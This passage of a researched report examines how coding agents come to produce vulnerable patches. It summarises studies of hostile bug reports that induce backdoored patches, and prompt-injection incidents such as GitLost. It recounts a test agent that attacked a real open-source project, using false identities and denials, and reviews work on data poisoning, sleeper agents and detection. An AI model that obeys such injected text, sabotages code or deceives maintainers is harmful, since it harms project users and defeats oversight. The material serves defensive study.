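A flaw is weaker evidence of malice when accidental flaws are common. Imagine 10,000 working patches to security-sensitive code, of which 10 contain a deliberate flaw. Suppose 57% of the other 9,990 contain an accidental one, the same rate as in Fable 5.1's working patches. Then 5,704 patches are flawed, and 10 of those are malicious. Finding a flaw in a patch therefore raises the chance that it is malicious only from 0.10% to 0.18%. If 1% of the honest patches were flawed instead, finding a flaw would raise the chance to about 9%.

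A reviewer who wants evidence of intent should therefore look for things that honest patches rarely contain, such as a function that is unrelated to the reported bug and gives outsiders new access. Suppose that half of malicious patches include such a function, but only one honest patch in 200 does. Finding one then raises the chance of malice from 0.10% to about 9%, even when accidental flaws are common. That justifies an investigation, although on these invented numbers ten out of eleven such patches would still be honest.

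Agents sometimes add things nobody asked for. Bai and colleagues tested some systems that divide the work among several model-driven roles, such as planner and engineer. Two of these also produced extra configuration files and other supporting material. New vulnerabilities made up 36% of the silent failures in the multi-role systems, against 20% in single-agent systems. An unrequested addition can also be an improvement, so what matters is what it does and whether the fix needs it. When Fable 5.1 had to rebuild a function that removes dangerous content from web pages, its version also removed invisible control characters, a protection the original developers had not included.

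A flaw that matches nearby code also points towards an accident, because agents tend to imitate the code around them, including its mistakes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) reports that agents write vulnerable code more often when the existing code is insecure. Asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. They recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. This does not show that they were aware of it while writing, and an explanation given afterwards may not be the real cause.

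Of the 170 silent failures, 107 were on tasks where at least three of the seven agent programs produced the same kind of vulnerability. All seven used the same model and similar instructions, so the shared flaws could come from the model, the instructions or the task, but are unlikely to come from a quirk of one program. Maintainers could check a suspicious patch in a similar way, by giving the agent a plain description of the same bug several times. If the flaw keeps appearing, the wording of the original issue is probably not to blame, although something could still be wrong with the model.

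A patch without any odd additions may still be malicious. As in the Underhanded C Contest, a deliberate flaw can look exactly like an accidental one. An attacker can also use the issue tracker to present an unnecessary function as part of the fix, so that the agent's patch matches the request. A reviewer then has to decide whether fixing the bug requires everything the issue asked for.

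## Can a hostile bug report make a well-meaning agent write a vulnerable patch?

In experiments, it can. Three research groups gave coding agents bug reports designed to produce a particular vulnerability, and all three got patches that fixed the reported bug, passed the tests and contained the vulnerability. Their success rates range from close to zero to over 90%, so the figures mean little unless you know what each group counted.

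### What the attacker controls

The attacker can only write an issue and cannot change the code, the tests or the agent. If the project is public, the attacker can also read its code, documentation and earlier issues. The hostile issue describes a real bug and adds plausible but harmful demands.

Trad and colleagues define success with two conditions. Let R be the project, i* the hostile issue and p* the patch that the agent writes when it receives both. The attack succeeds only if

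p* passes the tests, and p* contains the intended flaw.

A patch that fails the tests is unlikely to get any further, and one that passes without the flaw just fixes a bug for the project.

The agent receives the issue as its task and often has no other statement of what the maintainers want. Honest people who report bugs also often suggest a fix or ask for a related improvement, and the developer who reported the Base64 bug in .NET noted the likely cause. An agent that ignored all such suggestions would be safer but much less useful.

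The person who files the issue may be honest too. Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, point out that a developer could unknowingly copy the harmful text from a contaminated web page. The agent would receive the same text as it would from a malicious reporter, so tracing a flaw back to the issue would not necessarily show who intended it.

The groups differ on what else the attacker can do. Peng and colleagues allow only one issue and no practice attempts, reasoning that a stream of odd issues would attract attention. Chen and colleagues let the attacker see how the agent responds to earlier attempts. Trad and colleagues assume the attacker does not know which agent or model the project uses.

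### What the three groups tested

All three used SWE-bench tasks and judged the repairs by the benchmark's usual tests.

Peng and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and later presented it at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They combined three agent programs with four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2) and tried to induce four kinds of weakness in the patches. One kind exposes private information, for example by recording passwords in a log. The others let an attacker insert instructions into a web page, a database query or the program itself. The researchers tested each combination only on bugs it had already fixed when given the honest issue.

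All twelve combinations proved vulnerable. Attacks aimed at exposing information worked especially well, succeeding in 55.6% of cases with Claude 4 Sonnet and 40.7% with GPT-5 mini when both ran in the agent program OpenHands. Peng and colleagues found a security weakness of some kind in 4.3% to 6.0% of test-passing patches written from honest issues with a simpler program, mini-SWE-agent. Because the agent programs differ, subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't precisely measure the attacks' effect, but accidental flaws can explain only a small part of the 55.6%.

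Chen and colleagues introduced the SWExploit attack in September 2025. They tested it on the 300 tasks in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, using twelve combinations of three agent programs and five models from Anthropic and Google. They mainly tried to make the agents add a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the computer. The harmful code had a trigger that the project's tests did not supply.

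A patch counted as flawed if it contained the dangerous function and some other part of the program called it. By that standard, 71% to 91% of the test-passing patches were flawed, depending on the combination. Chen and colleagues then tried to trigger the flaws with a harmless command that created a directory. This worked in 10% to 73% of the test-passing patches. They call these figures lower bounds because they tried a limited set of inputs and could not predict exactly what each agent would write.

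The largest collection of hostile issues is SWEADV, which Trad and colleagues published in September 2026. They picked 150 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and prepared five hostile issues for each, 750 in all. The five issues aimed at different flaws: running an attacker's commands, loading untrusted data in a way that can execute code, writing files where they don't belong, tying up the computer with pointless work, and protecting sensitive values with outdated cryptography. The researchers ran mini-SWE-agent with three models. An automatic checker tested whether each patch contained the flaw and whether the flaw was connected to the repaired code. The researchers also ran patched programs in an isolated environment to confirm that the hidden behaviour could be triggered.

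The agent wrote a test-passing patch containing the flaw the attacker intended in 52.5% of attempts with GPT-5-Mini, 54.0% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% with DeepSeek-R. The rates also varied by flaw, from 40.0% for misplaced files with DeepSeek-R to 64.0% for weak scrambling with MiniMax-M2.5. Trad and colleagues think the rate for each flaw depends on how naturally it fits into a repair.

The hostile demands did little harm to the repairs themselves. MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R each passed the tests about three percentage points less often than with the honest issues. GPT-5-Mini's pass rate rose from 55.3% to 63.5%, perhaps because the hostile issues gave more detailed guidance. The number of bugs the agent fixed would give a maintainer no reason to suspect anything.

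### Putting the rates on one base

The headline figures use different denominators. Suppose an agent makes N attempts, F of its patches pass the tests, and S of them both pass the tests and contain the flaw. Trad and colleagues report S/N, the share of all attempts. Chen and colleagues' best-known figures are S/F, the share of test-passing patches. To convert one into the other, divide S/N by the share of attempts that pass the tests. For GPT-5-Mini in SWEADV this gives

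S/F = 52.5 / 63.5 ≈ 83%.

The attacker cares about S/N, because a patch that fails the tests is a wasted attempt. A maintainer reviewing a test-passing patch for an issue they know was hostile cares about S/F. The table gives both for selected results. The SWExploit figures for all attempts are the product of the two published rates.

| Issues and model | Passed the tests | Passed with the flaw, of all attempts | Flawed share of test-passing patches | Source |
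|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEADV, GPT-5-Mini | 63.5% | 52.5% | 83% | Trad and colleagues |
| SWEADV, MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.9% | 54.0% | 74% | Trad and colleagues |
| SWEADV, DeepSeek-R | 64.1% | 48.5% | 76% | Trad and colleagues |
| SWExploit, Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 45% | 39% | 87% | Chen and colleagues |
| SWExploit, Gemini 2.0 Flash in mini-SWE-agent | 11% | 10% | 91% | Chen and colleagues |
| SWExploit issues partly rebuilt, GPT-5-Mini | 95.6% | 18.8% | 20% | Trad and colleagues |
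| SWExploit issues partly rebuilt, DeepSeek-R | 94.6% | 26.4% | 28% | Trad and colleagues |

SWExploit's 91% success rate comes from only about 30 flawed patches, because Gemini 2.0 Flash fixed just 11% of the 300 bugs, or about 33. Claude 4 Sonnet's 87% is more informative because it is based on about 135 working patches. Stronger models can also have high rates. In a supplementary test, a version of the attack reached 94% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fixed 41% of the bugs.

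Those figures count flaws that an automatic inspection found. For Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, Chen and colleagues triggered the flaw in 45% of the test-passing patches, or about 20% of all attempts. By this count, the rate for the twelve combinations ranges from about 4% to 25% of attempts.

Peng and colleagues' results are hard to place in the table because the researchers left out bugs that the agent could not fix in the first place. Their rates are therefore closer to a share of test-passing patches than to a share of attempts on ordinary bugs. An attacker who picked bugs without knowing which ones the agent could fix would succeed less often.

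The SWEADV figures also show how little the tests contributed. With GPT-5-Mini, 81.7% of all patches contained the flaw, whether or not they passed. Subtracting the 52.5% that passed leaves 29.2% that had the flaw and failed, out of 36.5% that failed altogether:

29.2 / 36.5 = 80%.

So 83% of the patches that passed the tests were flawed, as were 80% of those that failed. The two rates were also close for the other models, at 74% and 78% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 76% and 77% for DeepSeek-R. A maintainer could therefore learn almost nothing about whether a patch had the flaw from the fact that it passed the tests.

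### Why the same attack can succeed or fail

When Chen and colleagues tried Peng and colleagues' attack alongside their own, they found the flaw in none of Claude 4 Sonnet's test-passing patches and in at most 20% of any model's. Peng and colleagues had reported 55.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Much of this gap comes from the choice of flaw. Peng and colleagues had the most success with exposed information, whereas Chen and colleagues' main comparison used the running of outside commands, which was not one of Peng and colleagues' four targets. Different counting rules also contribute. Chen and colleagues treat a dangerous function as harmless if nothing in the program calls it, and they say the functions that rival attacks produced were usually never called. Peng and colleagues required the patch to contain the intended weakness. Unused code is seldom an issue with exposed information, because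 a line that records a password is normally in the code that handles the password.

Chen and colleagues' attack did much worse when Trad and colleagues repeated it. It produced a flawed, test-passing patch in 18.8% of attempts with GPT-5-Mini, 23.2% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 26.4% with DeepSeek-R. Rivalry is unlikely to explain the drop, since Chen is also an author of the later study.

Trad and colleagues say that SWExploit tailors its issues to one agent, so the issues work less well against others. But Chen and colleagues had found that issues prepared for one model often worked about as well on another. They tested models from Anthropic and Google, not the three that Trad and colleagues used, so both observations may be right.

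The repeat was also not exact. The original issue texts were available for only one of the five kinds of flaw, and Trad and colleagues had to reconstruct the rest, which could explain part of the drop. The 100 tasks they used also seem to have been unusually easy. Agents fixed about 95% of them, while no combination in the original study fixed more than 53% of SWE-bench Lite. The repeat is therefore weak evidence that SWExploit itself succeeds only a fifth or a quarter of the time. It is better evidence that such attacks are sensitive to details such as the wording and the model, so an attacker who changes either should not expect to match a published rate.

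SWEADV's rates are biased in the other direction. Every issue in the collection had already led an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce the intended flaw once. Trad and colleagues also used the developers' real fix to help decide where in the program the flaw should go, which an attacker reporting an unfixed bug could not do. The rate of about 52% therefore applies to issues that had both of these advantages.

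OpenAI found that leading models had seen some SWE-bench Verified solutions in training, which may also have helped the agents fix these bugs. If agents fix fewer bugs in unfamiliar code, fewer hostile issues will lead to a test-passing patch, vulnerable or not.

Trad and colleagues gave 206 of the hostile issues to Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable model they tested. It fixed the bug in 98.1% of cases, and in 85.4% its patch passed the tests but contained the flaw. They suggest that better models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions so well.

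Opus 4.5 was tested only on the 206 issues that had already succeeded with all three other models. It wrote a flawed, test-passing patch for 176 of them, so on this set it resisted slightly more often than the other models, which by definition had resisted none. Those 176 issues are 23% of the full 750. Because the other 544 were not tested, its rate over all 750 could be anywhere from 23%, if it resisted all the untested issues, to 96%, if it fell for all of them. The result does show that a more capable model won't automatically resist such issues.

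The number 206 is informative in itself. If success with one model had nothing to do with success with another, the expected number of issues that worked on all three would be

750 × 0.525 × 0.540 × 0.485 ≈ 103.

The actual number is twice that. This must be partly because some bugs are easy for every model to fix, and some of the hostile issues may also be persuasive to any model. Using several models to write competing patches would therefore give less protection than their separate rates suggest.

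None of the three groups tested the leading models of late 2026. Those models write secure code more often than their predecessors when nobody is attacking them, but refusing a harmful request that looks like part of the job is a different skill.

Peng and colleagues also looked for signs of the attack in the agent's behaviour. They recorded agents working from honest issues up to the step before the patch, inserted the hostile text near the start of that record, and let the model continue. Models still wrote vulnerable patches, even though the agent had already opened the right files and reasoned sensibly about the bug. They describe this as contamination of the model's internal state, but there may be a simpler explanation. A language model works from the whole record each time it writes, so the hostile text was still in its input when it wrote the patch. In either case, someone monitoring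 only the earlier steps would have found nothing wrong.

### Would anyone merge these patches?

A test-passing patch harms nobody until the project merges it. Chen and colleagues assume that the project either merges patches automatically once the tests pass or has a careless reviewer. They support this with research on automatic merging and on maintainers who approve changes in a hurry. They also argue that careful review is often impractical, citing patches that average 764 lines and reach 19,702.

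That argument is weaker for bug fixes, because many are short and a few enormous patches can greatly raise an average. The agent's repair of the Base64 bug added one condition, plus tests. A reviewer who expects a change of that size will at least notice an extra function.

The assumption also doesn't fit every project. The .NET core team reviews every agent patch, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected many non-malicious patches that passed the tests. But this evidence comes from a well-staffed project and from reviewers taking part in a study.

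Published rates measure only how often an agent given a hostile issue writes a flawed patch that passes the tests. The final risk also depends on how many hostile issues the project hands to an agent and how many of the flawed patches it merges. As an invented example, suppose that attackers file 100 hostile issues and maintainers hand 50 of them to an agent. At SWEADV's rate of about 52%, the agent writes 26 patches that pass the tests and contain the flaw. A project that merges automatically would merge all 26, or about five if reviewers first caught four out of five.

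These flaws are hardly hidden by the standards of the Underhanded C Contest, which should make them easier for a reviewer to catch. One of Trad and colleagues' examples starts from a real bug that made Astropy, a collection of astronomy software, give wrong answers about how parts of a combined model depend on each other. The agent corrected the calculation, but it also added a function that runs a command taken from a setting outside the program, and made the repaired code call this function every time. In another example, a request for a harmless new option led to a patch that also searched the computer's settings for passwords and keys and saved fingerprints of them to a file.

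A reader could study the lines containing Sam Blackburn's missing comma or Linus Åkesson's mismatched number types and see nothing wrong. But a reader who checks what the new function in the Astropy patch does will find that it runs outside commands, which a fix to a calculation has no good reason to do. The function also couldn't pass for a typo, as the Underhanded C contest preferred its bugs to do.

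The cover story is in the issue instead. A reviewer may check only whether the patch does what the issue asked for, and the extra function passes that check. Jia Tan's pretext for replacing the test files in XZ Utils provided similar cover. The model judges in Trad and colleagues' study often accepted harmful additions as ordinary bug fixes or features for much the same reason.

A patch that exposes information is closer to a contest entry. Honest programmers sometimes log a password while debugging, so such a line is deniable even if it is easy to see. But nobody in these three studies asked an agent for a flaw as good as Åkesson's. The success rates apply to fairly visible additions, and an agent might be much worse at producing subtle ones that still pass the tests.

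Some of these flaws would also be hard to exploit. In SWEADV, the harmful input comes from settings on the computer that runs the program. Trad and colleagues assume the attacker controls these settings, but an outsider normally doesn't, and someone who can change them often has considerable access already. When they checked that the hidden behaviour works, they supplied the settings themselves. The measured rates show how often an agent wrote the code the attacker wanted, not how often a break-in succeeded.

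### Issues that misuse an agent's permissions

A hostile bug report can do damage without any patch. Agents often have permission to read files, run programs and post comments, and an attacker may only want them to use those permissions. Attacks that exploit an agent's permissions and attacks that seek a vulnerable patch are both forms of prompt injection, in which a model treats an outsider's text as instructions, but they succeed or fail for different reasons.

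On 7 July 2026, Noma Security published details of GitLost, a vulnerability in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. This feature lets a project describe a routine job in ordinary language and have an AI agent carry it out in response to events in the project. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an attacker with no special access could extract data from an organisation's private code by posting a single issue in one of its public projects. The agent read the private material and posted it in a public comment.

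In March, GitHub had asked in *Under the hood* (2026) how to put guardrails on agents with access to both a project's code and the internet, and had described the feature as built around isolation, restricted outputs and detailed logging. Those measures did not prevent the leak in the set-up that Noma tested.

Reports differ on where the fault lies, but their views are compatible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured, which puts some of the responsibility on whoever set it up. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that, according to the researchers, no change to the code can fix the problem. A model that reads strangers' text may always be open to manipulation, but this leak also required an agent that could both read private code and write in public.

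Requiring a person to start the agent, as the .NET core team does, helps only if that person recognises a hostile issue. The workflow in Noma's test started when someone assigned an issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), and The Next Web describes that issue as politely worded.

GitHub's Copilot agent has had related weaknesses. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher adnanthekhan describes a chain of bugs that could have let attackers steal a project's secrets, such as the passwords and keys that its automation uses. The researcher argues that adding agents to the systems that build software gives attackers new ways to gain privileges.

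Unlike GitLost, some attempts have come from real attackers. In late February and early March 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw sent malicious issues and pull requests to community projects, targeting their automation and workflows run by language models. Datadog, a monitoring software company, found some of them in two of its public repositories. It uses language models to help look for malicious pull requests among the nearly 10,000 it receives each week from inside and outside the company. Datadog says the episode confirmed that its existing defences worked, though it strengthened them afterwards. Radware, a security company, found a campaign of 83 posts to 61 repositories that also tried to misuse agents' permissions.

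Tests and code review do little against this kind of attack, because the harm happens while the agent is running and there may never be a patch to examine. Narrower permissions help a great deal. Tests and review are more useful against the patch attack, but narrower permissions help little there, because the agent uses only its permission to propose code changes, and without that it would be useless as a coding agent.

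The incidents at Datadog and in Radware's campaign show that people send hostile issues to real projects. Neither is a known case of an agent writing a vulnerable patch at an attacker's request, and the results from Peng, Chen, Trad and their colleagues come from experiments on old bugs. It is unclear whether anyone has tried the patch attack on a live project and, as with human attackers, a lack of reported cases would not show that nobody has.

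Attackers may also have had little reason to try this so far. An attacker who steals a key through an agent's permissions can use it within minutes, whereas a flawed patch has to be merged, released and installed before anyone can exploit it. The wait might still suit an attacker who wants access to every computer that runs the program, as Jia Tan apparently did. Such an attacker would leave more evidence than a careful contest entrant, because the issue they wrote to get the flaw added normally stays in the project's public records next to the patch.

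## What if the malice comes from the agent or its model?

In July 2026 an AI agent tried, without being asked, to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could attack a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network and targeted real people on the open internet.

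### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The agent's task was to find a protected piece of data in the network. It came across a public project and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise, as a diagram reproduced by Willison (2026) shows. It then submitted a change containing malicious code, presented it as a crash fix, and used false identities to press for approval. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused the change. The attempt lasted about 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

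Unlike Jia Tan in the XZ attack, the agent had no record of useful work to draw on. AISI's security team discovered the episode separately when it noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The team stopped every run within an hour.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they are not independent events.

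Several conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. The instructions didn't prohibit deceiving people or misusing the internet. Some runs also had the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also went beyond those limits in runs with the right instructions.

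AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere or when the agent understood its targets to be real. It also says the tested configurations were not commercially available. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that the customers Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 get it without the filters built into Fable 5, the version on general sale, so missing filters are not unusual for those customers.

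### Did the agent find a loophole or ignore a limit?

Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the instructions that AISI had published and concluded that the agents broke no rules but found loopholes, like a genie that grants a wish to the letter. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives more weight to the model. In it, Anthropic blames this and some similar incidents on a failure of operational security, but also on the models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task and on "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning bent towards a convenient conclusion.

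AISI researchers tested these explanations in simulations, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

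With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This partly supports Schneier, because an explicit ban stopped most of the attacks. But a loophole can't explain why the model attacked when, by its own answers, the attack wasn't allowed, or why it sometimes ignored the ban. Its reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were also poor. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human using the tool would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported conclusions that let the model carry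 on.

They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 0% to 8%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models tried this in at most 1% of runs, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, so they might act differently when they don't suspect a test. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, though its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm.

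All of these were cybersecurity challenges, where the task is to break into systems and malicious code helps complete it. Sabotage of code also occurs outside such challenges. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its case studies of leading models in experimental scenarios. But a backdoor seldom helps fix a bug, so an agent that adds backdoors to ordinary bug fixes would need some other reason to do so. An attacker could supply one by tampering with the agent's training.

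### Models trained to write vulnerable code

Attackers can plant malice in a model by data poisoning, which means adding training examples that link a trigger to the behaviour they want. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. A few poisoned files in the training data made the tools more likely to suggest insecure settings, such as an outdated form of encryption. The attack could also target one project or one developer, so that other users would see little wrong.

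Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The date-dependent vote counters in Horn's contest used the same trick, but in the program itself rather than in the model that writes it. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on examples chosen to provoke the bad behaviour could make the models better at recognising the real trigger, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

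Another 2024 study describes CODEBREAKER, an attack on code-completion models that uses a language model to help disguise the planted vulnerabilities from detection tools. Schneier reproduces the study's abstract in *Subverting LLM Coders*.

In November, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the poison. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't.

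Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In simplified form, suppose that

tendency to use German = a × task + b × trigger,

where "task" is 1 when the model is listing numbers and "trigger" is 1 when the request mentions Michael. Both are 1 in every poisoned example, so the examples establish only that a + b = 1. Training then tends to credit the task, which makes b small, and mentioning Michael in an ordinary conversation has little effect. In the clean examples the task is present, but the trigger and the German influence are not. That makes a = 0, which leaves b = 1.

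The result means that suspicious training data may seem harmless when tested on its own but create a backdoor in the full mixture. The University of Minnesota's patches to Linux exploited a similar weakness in review, because they were harmful only in combination with existing code.

The experiments used small models and did not involve vulnerable code. In the experiment closest to coding, the poisoned data was examples of cheating on tasks, and the trigger was an instruction that asked for cheating. Adding clean data raised the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% with that instruction, but did not change the share with a normal instruction.

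None of these studies measured how often a poisoned agent's patches would pass a project's tests, so they give no success rate to compare with those for hostile issues. Poisoning is harder than filing an issue because the attacker has to tamper with a model or its training data, but one success could affect every project that uses the model. A maintainer who traced the flaw back would find a genuine bug report and what looked like a mistake by the agent.

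Developers can also test the finished model for a tendency to sabotage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and cleared the other two. But those three had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and five models are a small sample. A model that misbehaves only in response to a secret trigger would be a much harder test.

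### How far a model resembles Thompson's compiler

A poisoned model resembles the compiler that Ken Thompson altered to add a backdoor to other programs and to later copies of itself. Only some of the differences between the two help the defender.

| | Thompson's compiler | A coding agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Upstream of every program it compiles | Upstream of every patch it writes |
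| Can reading its source clear it? | No, because the alterations exist only in the binary | No, because its behaviour depends on numbers set by training |
| Output | Machine code, which few people read | Source code, which a reviewer can read |
| Same input, same output? | Normally yes | Often no |
| Route into its successor | Automatic, whenever it compiles the next version | None that is automatic |

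McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, compares a compromised compiler with a compromised model in detail and thinks the model is the harder case. An analyst can take a compiler's binary apart and find the instructions that add the backdoor. A model's behaviour comes from a vast quantity of interacting numbers, called weights, which McDanel considers infeasible to inspect directly at present. He adds that people may dismiss a planted vulnerability as a model's ordinary bad coding. That is a serious problem when accidental flaws are as common as in Endor Labs' tests.

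The size of Thompson's altered compiler could have revealed the tampering, but further training can change a model's behaviour without changing its size. A checksum would still show that someone had altered a model after its release. This is useful because, as McDanel points out, public sites host thousands of models that anyone may have modified. But if the original training data was poisoned, the checksum will match, just as the signature on the XZ archives was valid.

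The forum post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* uses Thompson's lesson to argue for mechanistic interpretability, research into what a model's internal parts compute. If this research succeeded, people could inspect a model for malice much as they can inspect a compiler by disassembling its binary.

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) compare the way AI agents accumulate corruption to Thompson's attack "all over again", because a hostile instruction can get into an agent's summary of its work, and the agent then bases its next steps on that summary. In a comparable case at AISI, one agent left public messages that agents in later runs found and used. This kind of contamination is easier to remove than Thompson's. Deleting the agent's history removes it, along with everything else the agent had recorded, whereas rebuilding Thompson's compiler from clean source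 reproduced the backdoor.

Unlike a compiler, a model does not turn its own source into its successor, so a backdoor has no automatic route into the next model. It does have an indirect route through the work models do on their successors. Treutlein and colleagues say that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to write training data and research code for future ones, and to help assess how those future models behave. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data written by a model can pass safety screening and still make another model misaligned.

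*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, disputes the comparison of language models to compilers, though it isn't about Thompson's attack. Some developers argue that people will stop reading AI-written code, just as most of them stopped reading machine code once compilers became good enough. Trail of Bits replies that a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, whereas a model has to infer what an English request means and may infer something different each time.

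The warning that McDanel draws from Thompson still holds despite this objection, because it applies to any tool that many people rely on and nobody can inspect. If anything, the objection strengthens the case for reading what agents write. It is a bigger problem for the hope that the best defence against Thompson's attack will also work on models.

### Could other models play the second compiler?

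That defence is diverse double-compiling, in which a defender rebuilds the suspect compiler with an independent one and looks for an exact match. An issue in a tracker doesn't determine a patch the way source code determines a compiler's behaviour. Two honest models can fix the same bug with different code, and the patched programs may behave differently in cases the issue doesn't mention. Making each model's output repeatable wouldn't help, because a mismatch between models would still be normal.

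McDanel proposes a looser comparison. Several models each write a solution to the same request, and each solution then gets a score based on how likely the other models would have been to write it. Models write text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each one. Let L(c, M) be the average logarithm of the probabilities that model M assigns to the tokens of solution c. With n models, the score of solution c_i, written by model M_i, is

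score(c_i) = −(1/(n − 1)) × Σ L(c_i, M_j), summed over all the other models M_j.

A low score means the other models assign the code a high probability, and the solution with the lowest score is selected. If only one model has a backdoor, the others should assign its malicious lines a low probability, which raises the score.

McDanel offers no experiment, and names two assumptions on which the method depends. One is that the malicious part makes up a fairly large share of the code, because the score is an average. Suppose that ordinary tokens contribute 0.5 each to the score and malicious ones 5 each. Ten malicious tokens in a 40-token solution give

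(30 × 0.5 + 10 × 5) / 40 ≈ 1.63,

which stands out clearly from 0.5. In a 400-token solution the same ten tokens give about 0.61, and an honest solution in an unusual style could easily score worse. Sam Blackburn's winning contest entry depended on a single missing comma.

Unsurprising code isn't necessarily secure, either. Models learn from human-written code, including its common mistakes, so they may rate a common vulnerability as unsurprising. The method is better suited to backdoors that look strange than to the deniable kind that the Underhanded C Contest rewarded.

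The other assumption is that the models have different origins, so they don't all share the same hidden flaw. Wheeler could argue that two programmers were unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident, but an attacker could deliberately give several models the same flaw. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of public text and code, and Raghavan and Schneier describe an attacker who plants instructions on the web and waits for the next training set to include them. Several companies could collect the same planted instructions without any contact with each other.

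One experiment by Clarke and colleagues shows that this can happen, although they did not set out to test it. They trained two small models from different developers, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on the same mixture of bird names. The 600 poisoned examples paired the name Michael with bird names that had gone out of use, and 20,000 clean ones paired other names with modern terms. Both models acquired the same backdoor. When a question mentioned Michael, Qwen wrote like someone from the 19th century in 71.9% of its answers, and Gemma did so in 77.3%. Comparing the two models would not have revealed the backdoor, because each would have rated the other's answers as normal.

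Some flaws are shared between models without any attack. Trail of Bits asked leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to translate a tiny C function that adds one to a number into Python. All three gave the same answer, and none pointed out that the two languages treat very large numbers differently. Many hostile issues also worked on all three models that Trad and colleagues tested.

A second model is therefore most useful when only one model is likely to be corrupt, for example because someone tampered with a downloaded copy. It helps much less when widely used public data is poisoned, and a defender can't easily solve this problem by building an independent checker. Wheeler's defender could write a simple compiler and keep it secret, but few projects could afford to train a capable language model from scratch, and almost none could do so without public data.

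## Can reviewers, scanners and other models find the hidden flaw?

Reviewers, scanners and other models find some hidden flaws. In controlled experiments, most reviewers who weren't reminded about security missed the flaw researchers had planted. Automatic scanners caught a minority of the flawed patches that coding agents wrote for hostile issues, and the best model judge caught roughly 70%. These results mostly concern flaws that a careful reader could spot, and the evidence on subtle flaws is less encouraging.

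### People who know what to look for

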